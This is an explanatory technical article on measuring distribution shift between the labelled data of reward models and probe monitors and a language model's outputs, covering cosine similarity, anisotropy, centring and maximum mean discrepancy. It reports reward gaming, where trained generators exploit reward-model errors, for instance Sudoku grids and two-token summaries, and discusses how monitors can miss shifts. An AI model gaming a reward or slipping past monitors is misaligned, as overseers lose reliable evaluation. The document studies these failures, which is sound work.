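# Measuring distribution shift between training data and model outputs in representation space

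## What is compared, and why the outputs move away from the labelled data

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a machine-learning system learned from and the data people later use it on. It matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because developers use other trained systems to evaluate what these models write. A *reward model* scores responses, and developers then train the language model to write responses that score higher. A *monitor* flags unwanted behaviour, such as deception or help with a cyberattack. Both learn from a fixed body of labelled text, the *labelled set*, and then evaluate unlabelled text. If the new text is unlike the labelled set, their evaluations may be wrong, and there are no labels to check them against.

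One way to check for distribution shift is to compare how a neural network encodes the labelled data and the model's current outputs. As it processes a text, the network turns it into long lists of numbers, and researchers can measure how far the numbers for the outputs lie from those for the labelled data. Several measures of this distance are in common use, and they can give different results for which of two sets of outputs has moved further.

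### Reward models and probes

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks into three steps. First, people give feedback on samples of the language model's writing. Next, a reward model learns to imitate that feedback. Finally, reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score, adjusts the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out that reinforcement learning needs too many attempts for a user to practically grade each one, and that a learned reward can grade them in the user's place.

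The feedback is often a set of comparisons. In the set-up that Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe, the starting model writes two responses to the same prompt and an annotator picks the better one. The reward model gives each response a number r. Training assumes that a person prefers response a to response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and it minimises the average of

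−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

over the labelled pairs. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself.

The monitors that matter most here are *probes*, small classifiers that read the internal numbers of a language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that covers most of the field. Developers run each labelled text through the language model and record the numbers from one fixed place inside it. They then train a logistic regression or a small neural network to predict the yes-or-no label from those numbers. In use, the probe raises an alarm whenever its output exceeds a threshold. The probes in that paper are trained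 to detect cyberattack requests in what users send to Google's Gemini models, while other probes monitor what a model writes. Probes need little extra compute because the language model already computes the numbers they read. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they use about a million times less compute than monitors that are themselves language models.

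### Why the outputs differ from the labelled text

In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the system that acts, which here is the model writing the text. Text from the current version of that model is *on-policy*. Text from any other source, including an earlier version of the same model, is *off-policy*. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the on-policy setting, where the detector runs on the model's own generations, as the most common one for lie detectors.

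The responses a reward model scores move away from its labelled data because training changes the model that produces them. At the first update, the labelled pairs come from the model being trained, so they are on-policy, but they stay fixed as later updates change that model. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) therefore treats the old preferences as off-policy data, which make the reward model a steadily less reliable guide to current responses. Developers usually limit the drift with a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how differently the current and starting models spread probability over responses. They don't want to eliminate the drift, because training is meant to find better responses than the starting model gave. Leike and colleagues therefore call for a reward model that is accurate in states the policy has never visited, but they know of no principled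 way to get one.

Reward models can fail badly outside their labelled data, and this is easiest to see where correctness is a matter of fact. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model to tell valid Sudoku grids from invalid ones, using 400,000 labelled grids that all ended in the digit 1. It reached 96.5% accuracy on held-out grids of the same kind. It accepted only 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in another digit. A generator trained against this reward model soon earned an average score above 0.8, which should mean that over 80% of its grids were valid, but fewer than 10% were. In a similar failure with real text, the shortest summary in one labelled set had seven tokens (words or pieces of words), but a summariser trained on the resulting reward came to produce summaries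 of two tokens or fewer more than 90% of the time. When the score rises while true quality stalls or falls, researchers call this reward model overoptimisation.

New labels narrow the gap between the labelled data and the model's outputs. Casper and colleagues note that, in practice, developers repeat the three steps or run them at the same time, so that people also judge newer outputs. This labelling costs money and takes time, and the model's outputs keep changing between rounds.

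The labelled data for a probe is often off-policy from the start. A developer who wants to catch a rare and dangerous behaviour may have few or no genuine examples of it, so developers usually have a model write some. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write their training messages. Such staged text can differ "in texture" from a model's own, even when the staging prompt includes excerpts of the model's real reasoning (*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, 2026). Labelled data can also differ from real use because of training costs. Kramár and colleagues left very long inputs out of their training data, although users do send them, because including them raised the cost of training more than tenfold.

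### From a text to a vector

A language model splits a text into tokens and passes them through a stack of *layers*, each a round of computation. After every layer, the model has one list of numbers for each token. Each list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number, often thousands in total. A *representation* of a text is the vector that a network computes for it at a chosen layer and token position. Researchers choose the layer partly by trial and error. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B because an early probe did best there in cross-validation. Kramár and colleagues also use a layer from the middle.

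A text of 200 tokens yields 200 vectors at that layer, but most comparisons need one. Reducing these to one is called *pooling*. One common choice is to take the last token's vector. In these models, each vector depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the whole text. The other common choice is to average the vectors over all tokens. For a linear probe with weights w, averaging the vectors before scoring gives the same result as averaging the token scores, because the mean of w·x is w times the mean of x. Taking the highest token score generally gives a different result. Kramár and colleagues prefer this kind of maximum for long inputs, where an average dilutes a short harmful passage.

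Pooling also affects a comparison of two sets. In McKenzie and colleagues' data, the synthetic test messages averaged 99 tokens, while the averages for the outside test sets ranged from 23 to 804. An average over 800 tokens will usually fluctuate less than one over 20, so a change in length alone can alter the spread of the pooled vectors.

The *head* of a reward model or probe is the last part, which turns the representation into a score. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) divides a simple deep network the same way, with all layers but the last building the representation and the last acting as a linear predictor on top of it. Developers typically make a reward model by replacing the part of a language model that predicts the next token with a head that outputs one number. The main argument for comparing representations instead of words is that the head receives only the representation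 vector, so two texts with the same vector get the same score.

A comparison in representation space can miss some shifts. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested ways to detect shifts in image data. They warn that any map to fewer dimensions sends many inputs to the same point, so the inputs can change while their vectors stay the same. They expected such cases to be very rare unless someone engineers them. That expectation is less safe for a language model trained with reinforcement learning, because training rewards outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

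The labelled texts and the outputs must also pass through the same network. A finished reward model is frozen, so a given text always gets the same vector. A probe uses the monitored model's own representations, so if developers train that model further, even the old labelled texts get new vectors. Comparing stored vectors from the old version with vectors from the new one would then mix changes in the writing with changes in the network.

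### Covariate shift and changed labels

*Covariate shift* is a change in which inputs x occur, p(x), while the correct label y for each input, p(y|x), stays the same. The Sudoku case is an example, because the rules stayed the same but grids with new endings appeared. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that every new input could also have occurred in the labelled data, which the Sudoku grids violate. Language models technically meet this condition, as Ackermann and colleagues observe, because they give every possible response a probability above zero. In practice, though, a finite labelled set will not contain a response with a probability of one in a trillion.

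A reward model can become less accurate as the policy changes, even when human preferences stay the same. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's inability to reproduce those preferences exactly. Training finds the best approximation, which depends on the responses used. Let θ° be the parameters that minimise the loss on responses from the starting model, and θ* those that minimise it on responses from the current one. On current responses, θ° can never do better than θ* and generally does worse, even with unlimited labels from the starting model. They illustrate this with a toy policy that picks points in a plane and a reward model with only four hidden units. The reward model ranks points accurately around the policy's first position, but its accuracy falls quickly as the policy moves away.

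A change in the correct labels is a different problem. The survey *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) gives a medical example, in which a system learns to predict "remission" or "complications" and the hospital later widens what it counts as a complication, so the correct labels change even though the patients are the same. For a reward model, the equivalent would be a company telling its annotators to stop favouring flattering replies. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a simpler example with two Gaussian inputs whose distributions stay the same while their relation to the label changes. Comparing the inputs can't detect this change, and neither can comparing their representations, however good the measure.

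Garg and colleagues prove that, even when the inputs do move, unlabelled data cannot determine a classifier's accuracy without assumptions about the kind of shift. Their example has one numerical input and two classes, each with its own bell curve. Suppose the curves for class 0 and class 1 are centred at −1 and 1 with unit variance, the classes are equally common in the labelled set, and nine-tenths of the new inputs come from the curve at −1. Two kinds of shift could produce these same inputs. If class 0 has become more common, a classifier that always answers "class 0" is wrong 10% of the time. If each input value has kept the label odds it had before, which is called covariate shift, the same classifier is wrong about 28% of the time.

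Covariate shift in the texts can become a change of labels in representation space, where an unlabelled comparison cannot detect it. Suppose that sound and faulty proofs of some kind get nearly the same vector, and that the labelled set held mostly sound ones. If the language model starts to write faulty ones, the correct label for that vector flips, even though the correct label for each text has not changed.

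### Three questions that get confused

Suppose that the answers in a labelled set average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 50.

Whether the two sets differ at all is a yes-or-no question for a statistical test, and the result depends heavily on how much data there is. With 100,000 answers in each set, a one-word difference in average length is about 4.5 standard errors, which is far more than chance would explain but of no practical interest.

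The distance between the two distributions is a size, and more data makes the estimate more precise without making it larger. The size must be given in a unit. A difference of one word, for example, is also a fiftieth of a standard deviation, which is a small shift in either unit.

A batch of outputs can differ clearly from the labelled data even when a typical output in it looks ordinary. If the lengths of labelled answers follow a bell curve, about one in six is at least 250 words long, so a single answer of that length is not unusual. But if a batch of 100 answers averages 250 words, its average is ten standard errors from the labelled average, which is clear evidence of a shift. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat the case of a single new item as a separate problem, anomaly detection, and say that their tests on whole samples cannot decide whether any given item is out of place.

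Rabanser and colleagues point out that data shift constantly in practice and that many of these shifts are benign.

### Two batches in two dimensions

The choice of unit hardly matters for answer lengths, but for vectors it can reverse the result, as a two-dimensional example shows. In this example, the labelled representations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean (10, 0) and independent coordinates, with a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 0.2 along the second. They form a long, narrow cloud well away from the origin. Real representations also tend to share a common direction and have a very uneven spread, two traits that together are called *anisotropy*.

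Two batches of new outputs arrive, each with the same spread as the labelled set:

| | Mean | Standard deviations | Plain distance from the labelled mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled set | (10, 0) | 2 and 0.2 | – |
| Batch A | (12, 0) | 2 and 0.2 | 2 |
| Batch B | (10, 1) | 2 and 0.2 | 1 |

Batch A's mean is twice as far from the labelled set's mean as batch B's is, but this may not be enough to conclude that batch A has shifted further.

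## Cosine similarity

A common way to compare two representations is by the angle between them. The *cosine similarity* of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|),

where u·v is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) and |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

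### From two vectors to two sets

Cosine similarity compares two vectors, but a labelled set and a batch of outputs may each contain thousands. Researchers therefore take the cosine between the two sets' mean vectors, average the cosine over every pair of one output and one labelled text, or find the labelled text with the highest cosine for each output.

In the two-batch example, the cosine between batch A's mean and the labelled mean is 1, because (12, 0) and (10, 0) point in the same direction. For batch B it is 10/√101, or about 0.995. Cosine similarity therefore shows almost no shift in either batch. It misses batch A's shift entirely because only the length of the mean changed, and the formula divides out length. The head may still respond to that change. For example, a linear head with weights (1, 0) would give the labelled mean a score of 10 and batch A's mean a score of 12. Differences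 in length matter most in the middle layers, where probes are often applied, because many language models rescale all vectors to a similar length just before the final head.

Averaging over pairs discards other information. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (Chang, Halder et al., 2023) derives a shortcut for computing the average. When every vector is scaled to length one, the cosine of a pair is just its dot product. Because the dot product is linear, the average over all pairs equals the dot product of the two sets' mean scaled vectors. This means only one vector needs to be stored for a whole training set. However, two batches with the same mean scaled vector always get the same average similarity to the training set, even if one is a single cluster and the other is several.

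For example, suppose that the labelled texts form two equal clusters of length-one vectors, one 60° above the horizontal axis and one 60° below it. Three batches of outputs, also of length one, would compare with them as follows:

| Batch of outputs | Cosine between means | Average over pairs | Cosine to nearest labelled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clusters, equally | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Upper cluster only | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
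| On the axis, between the clusters | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average cosine over pairs is the same whether or not the outputs no longer cover a cluster. It also places the batch on the axis, where there are no labelled texts, closer to the labelled set than the labelled set is to itself. The cosine between means is 1.00 for that batch. Only the nearest-text cosine shows that the batch lies away from the labelled texts, but it doesn't detect the missing cluster. Detecting that would require a search from each labelled text to its nearest output. The nearest-text cosine also tends to rise with the size of the labelled set, because a bigger set gives each output more chances of a close match.

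In *Beyond frequency measures*, Liu, Gerdes and Deltorn (2026) used both averages to find scientific terms whose meaning had changed, and both did poorly. For each of about 500 astrophysics terms, they compared a language model's vectors for the term in abstracts from 2010 and from 2024. Experts had marked 27% of the terms as changed. Of the 20 terms with the largest shift by the cosine between means, only 10% were on the experts' list, which is worse than picking at random. The average over pairs reached 35%. A statistic that compares the gap between the means with the spread in each direction reached 75%. Word frequency may explain some of that lead, because the statistic also rose as terms became more common, and growth in frequency alone also reached 75%.

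### Why unrelated texts can score 0.9

A cosine is hard to interpret without a baseline. If vectors in 4,096 dimensions are *isotropic*, meaning spread equally in all directions around the origin, the cosines of unrelated pairs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, about 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 would then be more than six standard deviations above that average.

The vectors of real language models are usually far from isotropic. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (Biswas, Gupta and Mukherjee, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.83 between a cortisol reading and stock-market volatility for three biomedical models combined. In one of the models, cortisol was closer to the stock market (0.85) than to "stress hormone" (0.77).

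A simple model of anisotropy explains such scores. Suppose that every vector is the sum of a part m that all texts share and a part z that varies from text to text and averages zero. The dot product of two unrelated vectors is then |m|² plus terms that average zero, and the squared length of each vector averages |m|² + E|z|², where E denotes an average over texts. If z spreads over many directions, the cosine of two unrelated texts is therefore about

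|m|² / (|m|² + E|z|²).

If the shared part makes up nine-tenths of the squared length, unrelated texts score about 0.9.

The baseline cosine differs greatly between models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average cosine between different prompts of around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, but around 0.8 in a Pythia model. The baseline can also differ within one model. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), ten unrelated sentences had an average cosine of 0.9999 using the final internal state of a Mamba model, and 0.453 using its averaged token outputs. A cosine of 0.7 could therefore be high or low, depending on the model and which of its vectors are compared. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports cosines above 0.90 for unrelated questions in several Qwen models, and corrects for this by subtracting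 a random-pair baseline for each model and layer.

Averaging over tokens also makes the baseline depend on text length. In *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, Mitra and Kumar (2026) treat each token's vector as a shared part plus independent noise. Averaging n tokens keeps the shared part and divides the noise's expected squared length by n, so longer texts get higher cosines whatever they are about. They confirmed this with random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, where each token's noise had about 41 times the squared length of the shared part. With those values, their formula gives an average cosine of about 0.33 for two unrelated 20-token texts and 0.95 for two unrelated 800-token texts.

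Tokens in real text are not independent, but length matters there too. Mitra and Kumar took 164 programming problems, each with a solution in four programming languages, and measured how close the Python solution was to the others in four code models. The ratio of the shortest solution's token count to the longest's accounted for 52–75% of the variance in closeness. If training makes responses longer, their averaged vectors in a reward model may therefore appear to approach the labelled set while the content moves away from it.

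In some models, a single token is the main reason cosine similarity is high even between unrelated inputs. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports cosines of about 1.000 for essentially any two words, because one token near the start dominated the average. The remedy was to exclude the first position from the average.

### Where anisotropy comes from

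An early explanation was that rare tokens cause anisotropy. During training, a language model learns to lower the probability of every token except the correct one. A rare token is almost never correct, so training keeps pushing its vector in the same direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this explanation on models that read characters or bytes, which should suffer much less from rare tokens. All of them were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that worked purely with characters or bytes seemed even more anisotropic than the others. Speech transformers were anisotropic in every layer, and most image transformers were anisotropic in at least some layers. Most convolutional image networks, which have a different architecture, were not anisotropic.

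Godey and colleagues suspect that anisotropy comes from the attention mechanism, which sets how much each token's vector draws on the others. When they added the same vector to all inputs of an untrained transformer layer, its attention became more concentrated on particular tokens. As a BERT model trained, the vectors that control attention also drifted along shared directions while its attention became more concentrated. This suggests that anisotropy is useful to the model, although they say they have shown only a correlation.

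Machina and Mercer (2024), however, found in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the large Pythia models are isotropic, and that training tunes their final normalisation step to make them so. The cosine of 0.8 for a Pythia model in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* may be compatible with this, because that measurement leaves out the last layer. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) still finds Pythia models much more anisotropic than state-space models, which are language models that do not rely on attention.

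More recently, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* that anisotropy mostly forms early in training and then persists. They studied ten models at successive stages of training, identified the few directions along which a token's vectors varied most at the start, and measured how much of the training signal fell along them. Early on, these directions often received at least ten times as much of the signal per dimension as comparable other directions, and the effect weakened later. None of these accounts predicts the baseline for a given model and layer, so researchers still have to measure it.

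### What centring repairs

*Centring* means subtracting a mean vector from every representation before taking cosines. If all texts share the same part m, centring removes it, and unrelated texts score about 0 again. Godey and colleagues cite earlier work in which centring made the vectors of language models almost perfectly isotropic. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) centres the vectors of six recent models, following a 2018 method by Mu and Viswanath, who also removed the few directions along which word vectors vary most.

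The choice of which mean to subtract matters when measuring a shift. Subtracting each set's own mean moves both means to zero and removes any difference between them. Subtracting the labelled mean from both sets preserves the shift. In the two-batch example, batch A's mean becomes (2, 0) and batch B's becomes (0, 1). But the labelled mean becomes (0, 0), which has no direction, so its cosine with either batch mean is undefined. Subtracting the pooled mean of the two sets is no better, because their means then lie on opposite sides of the origin and have a cosine of −1 however small the shift is.

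The average over pairs has a related problem. When the centred labelled vectors point about equally in all directions, their mean scaled vector is close to zero. By the shortcut of Chang and colleagues, the average over pairs is then also close to zero, wherever the outputs are. Centring therefore helps when comparing individual texts, including when searching for the nearest labelled text, but it does not fix either average.

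Centring also leaves the uneven spread in place. The labelled set in the example is a long, narrow cloud, so half of its centred vectors lie within 6° of the first axis, and most cosines between them are close to 1 or −1. Whitening corrects this by evening out the spread as well as centring the data.

### Same predictions, different cosines

Cosines can also depend on a choice of scale that doesn't affect a model's predictions. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, prove this for a simple kind of recommender system. Its data are a matrix X with a row for each user and a column for each item, such as a film. Training fits two smaller matrices, A and B, so that XABᵀ is close to X. Each row of XA is a vector for a user, each row of B is a vector for an item, and their dot product predicts the user's interest in the item.

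One common training objective is to minimise

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²,

where the first term is the prediction error and the second, with a weight λ, discourages large values. A and B appear only as the product ABᵀ. Now take any diagonal matrix D without zeros on its diagonal, and replace A with AD and B with BD⁻¹. In the product, D and D⁻¹ cancel, so every prediction stays the same and so does the objective. But each coordinate of the item vectors has been divided by its own factor, and this changes the angles between them.

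Rescaling coordinates can change the cosine between two items without changing the scores a user gives them. For example, items with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. A user with the vector (3, 2) gives them dot-product scores of 5 and 1. If we multiply the user's second coordinate by 10 and divide the items' second coordinates by 10, the user becomes (3, 20) and the items become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The scores are still 5 and 1, but the cosine between the items is now 0.98. If we instead divide the user's original second coordinate by 10 and multiply the items' by 10, the scores still don't change, but the cosine is −0.98.

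In the extreme case where the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and found that three reasonable rescalings of the same trained model gave very different patterns of item cosines.

The result depends on the objective. If the second term is λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²) instead, it penalises the two sets of vectors separately, so rescaling changes the penalty and training determines the scale. The vectors can then only be rotated together, which does not change their cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines match what people mean by similarity.

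They expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, but do not prove it. The argument applies exactly to a layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Multiplying a unit's output by any positive number and dividing the next layer's weights for that unit by the same number leaves the network's predictions unchanged. The argument does not apply exactly to the vectors that pass between transformer layers, because the normalisation steps there use all coordinates together, so stretching one coordinate changes the others. Penalties on large weights further narrow the choice of scaling.

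A trained reward model also gives each text a single vector, so its cosines don't have the ambiguity of the recommender's. For deep networks, the lesson is only that a reward model's accuracy is not evidence that its cosines are meaningful, because another network could make the same predictions with different cosines.

### When ranks work better than cosines

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tests when cosine does badly in practice. The study covers 19 encoders (networks that turn a text into a vector), from 22 million to 7 billion parameters, and 19 ways of comparing vectors. Parupudi used each combination to score pairs of sentences from seven datasets with labels for similarity, paraphrase or logical implication, and measured success by the rank correlation between the scores and the labels.

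The share of total variance that falls on the single highest-variance coordinate best predicted cosine's performance. In the ten encoders where this share was below 1%, cosine had an average correlation of 0.602 with the labels, and the best alternative improved on it by only 0.001. In the other nine, cosine averaged 0.324 and the best alternative added 0.055. One rank-based method gave nearly all of this gain. It replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector and then correlates the ranks of the two vectors, so a coordinate a thousand times larger than the rest, which would dominate a cosine, counts only as the top rank.

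Four of the encoders show that this is a different matter from a high baseline:

| Encoder | Average cosine of random pairs | Variance on the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.4% |

E5-large has a higher baseline cosine between random texts than Qwen2.5-7B, yet it is among the models for which cosine works well. A baseline shared by all pairs does not change their ranking, whereas a single dominant coordinate can mask the differences that matter. A high baseline is therefore a reason to distrust fixed thresholds, but not enough to rule out cosine for ranking.

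Parupudi then removed the ten directions with the most variance from each encoder. In the nine encoders where cosine had performed poorly, its average correlation rose to 0.417, and the best alternative's advantage over it shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10%. In the other ten encoders, removing the top directions made cosine slightly worse, by 0.014, so those directions must have held useful information.

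The study compares pairs of short, mostly English texts and does not test whether ranks are better at detecting a shift between two sets. Ranks also have a weakness because rotating all the vectors can change them, even though it leaves every cosine unchanged.

### Encoders trained with cosine

Cosine similarity is easiest to justify when it was part of the training objective. In contrastive training, developers adjust an encoder so that matching texts get a high cosine and other texts a low one, so the angles carry the information that training was meant to capture. Steck and colleagues suggest training with cosine as one remedy for the problem they describe. In Parupudi's study, nine of the ten encoders on which cosine worked well had contrastive training, but E5-Mistral-7B also had it and did better with other measures. Biswas and colleagues found that two rounds of contrastive training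 increased the gap between one biomedical model's scores for related and unrelated pairs from 0.013 to 0.392.

Developers do not usually train reward models or chatbots this way. They could pass the labelled texts and the outputs through a separate contrastive encoder, and the cosines would then be a reasonable guide to how far the subject matter has shifted. But the reward model's head never receives those vectors. A sound proof and a copy with one wrong step may be nearly identical in the sentence encoder's representation space and far apart in the reward model's, or the reverse.

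## Maximum mean discrepancy and other comparisons of whole samples

The average cosine similarity over pairs loses most of what distinguishes two samples, and it has no built-in baseline. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) fixes the first problem by using a similarity that decreases with distance, and the second by comparing the similarity between the two samples with the similarity within each.

### Similarity within and between sets

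A *kernel* is a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two vectors are. The usual choice for MMD is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / (2s²)),

where |x − y| is the ordinary distance and s is the *bandwidth*, the length scale at which the kernel treats two vectors as similar. Identical vectors score 1, vectors one bandwidth apart score 0.61, and vectors three bandwidths apart score 0.01.

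Let P be the distribution of the labelled representations and Q that of the outputs. The squared MMD is

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y),

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. The first two terms are the average similarities within each set, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. If P and Q are equal, all three averages are the same and the result is zero.

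MMD improves on the average pairwise cosine in the example with two clusters of labelled texts. With s = 0.5, the squared MMD from the labelled set is 0 for the batch that covers both clusters equally, 0.50 for the batch that covers only the upper cluster, and 1.23 for the batch on the axis between the clusters. That last batch was the closest to the labelled set by average pairwise cosine.

Whether zero MMD implies equal distributions depends on the kernel. For any valid kernel, there is a map φ from the original vectors into another space, often one with infinitely many dimensions, such that k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y). MMD is the distance between the mean of φ(X) and the mean of φ(Y). If k is the plain dot product, called the linear kernel, MMD is the distance between the two mean vectors, so it can't detect a shift that leaves the mean unchanged. With a Gaussian kernel, the mean of φ(X) determines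 the whole distribution, so MMD is zero only if P = Q. Kernels with this property are called *characteristic*. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, list the Gaussian and Matérn kernels as characteristic and the linear kernel as a counterexample.

In practice there are m labelled vectors x₁, …, xₘ and n output vectors y₁, …, yₙ. The unbiased estimate, as Song and Chen (2021), in *A Fast and Effective Large-Scale Two-Sample Test Based on Kernels*, write it, replaces each expectation with an average:

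1/(m(m−1)) · Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) · Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(mn) · Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where the first two sums run over pairs with i ≠ j. Leaving out i = j matters because each vector has similarity 1 with itself, which would inflate the averages within the sets. Since the estimate averages zero when nothing has shifted, it often comes out slightly negative.

The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the sample size, so two sets of 10,000 texts give about 200 million. A faster approach is to divide both sets into blocks, compare vectors only within a block and combine the results. In timings by Song and Chen, their own block-based test took about a quarter of a second for two sets of 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions.

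MMD gets its name from an equivalent definition, as the largest gap between the means of f(X) and f(Y) over all functions f whose size and roughness the kernel limits. The function that attains this gap, the *witness function*, shows where the two sets differ. Up to a constant, its value at a vector is the average similarity to the outputs minus the average similarity to the labelled texts, so sorting outputs from highest to lowest value puts those that the labelled set represents least first. *Sample What You Say* (2026) uses the witness function as a training signal for language models because it measures how much a model overproduces or underproduces each outcome.

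### The permutation test

An estimate above zero may be due to chance. Researchers usually check with a *permutation test*, which Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, describe step by step:

1. Compute the estimate for the real sets.
2. Pool all m + n vectors, shuffle them, call the first m "labelled" and the rest "outputs", and compute the estimate again.
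3. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times.
4. Reject the hypothesis that P = Q at the 5% level if the real estimate exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

If P and Q are equal, the labels on the vectors are interchangeable, so the real estimate has the same distribution as the shuffled ones. The test is therefore valid for any kernel and bandwidth, but these choices affect its *power*, the probability that it rejects equality when P and Q differ.

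### The bandwidth decides which batch has moved further

Most researchers set the bandwidth s with the *median rule*, which makes it the median distance between all pairs of vectors in the pooled data. This keeps s from being so small that almost every pair scores 0, or so large that almost every pair scores 1. Reddi and colleagues point out that no theory explains when the rule works well.

In the two-batch example, both batches have the same spread as the labelled set, so the average similarity within each set is the same number, c. For a shift of Δ along an axis with standard deviation σ, the formula that Reddi and colleagues derive for two Gaussians then becomes

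MMD² = 2c · (1 − exp(−Δ² / (2(s² + 2σ²)))).

Batch A has Δ = 2 and σ = 2, while batch B has Δ = 1 and σ = 0.2. Four bandwidths give these results:

| Bandwidth s | Similarity within each set | Labelled set to A | Labelled set to B | MMD² for A | MMD² for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.080 |
| 1.6 | 0.485 | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.572 | 0.484 | 0.506 | 0.176 | 0.132 |
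| 20 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.0097 | 0.0025 |

At a bandwidth of s = 2, which is close to the median distance, batch A has moved further than batch B, but at s = 0.2 the squared MMD of B is more than four times that of A. The order flips at s = 1.6, where the two batches tie, and this bandwidth is only a fifth below 2.

With the narrow kernel, an output counts as similar to a labelled text only if the two are within a few tenths of each other. Batch B has moved five standard deviations along the second axis, so it has almost no such neighbours, while batch A still overlaps most of the labelled cloud. With the widest kernel, the squared MMD is close to the squared distance between the means divided by s², which is 4/400 for A and 1/400 for B. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026) prove this limit in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* and show that differences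 in covariance enter only at the next order, 1/s⁴. A Gaussian kernel with a wide bandwidth is still characteristic, but in a finite sample it mostly compares means.

The median rule can already give a bandwidth this wide. Across fifteen pairs of music collections, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski found that the squared MMD at the median bandwidth was always 0.64 to 0.67 times the value that the difference in means alone would predict. They then tested what the rule misses on real representations of music, audio and images, by drawing two samples of 780 items from the same collection and changing one in a known way. When they shifted the mean by a tenth of the sample's overall spread, or shrank the sample by a tenth towards its mean, the test rejected equality in all 20 runs in each of five representation spaces. But when they rotated the sample about its mean, by an amount matched to the size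 of the shift, the test rejected equality in at most 4 of 20 runs. A rotation changes which features vary together. In text, this might happen if a model's long answers used to be formal and are now casual, while the overall shares of long and formal answers stay the same.

With a bandwidth of roughly a quarter of the median distance, the test detected the rotation in at least 18 of 20 runs on music and audio. A bandwidth of a tenth of the median distance was too narrow, and the test missed most of the mean shifts. On images, no single Gaussian bandwidth succeeded in much more than half of the runs, but a kernel that sums absolute differences across coordinates succeeded in all 20. None of these are text representations, so the same bandwidths may not work for text.

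A wider bandwidth is sometimes better. *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) simulated two distributions that differ only in scale. The test's power was 10.1% with the median rule and 96.6% with a wider bandwidth.

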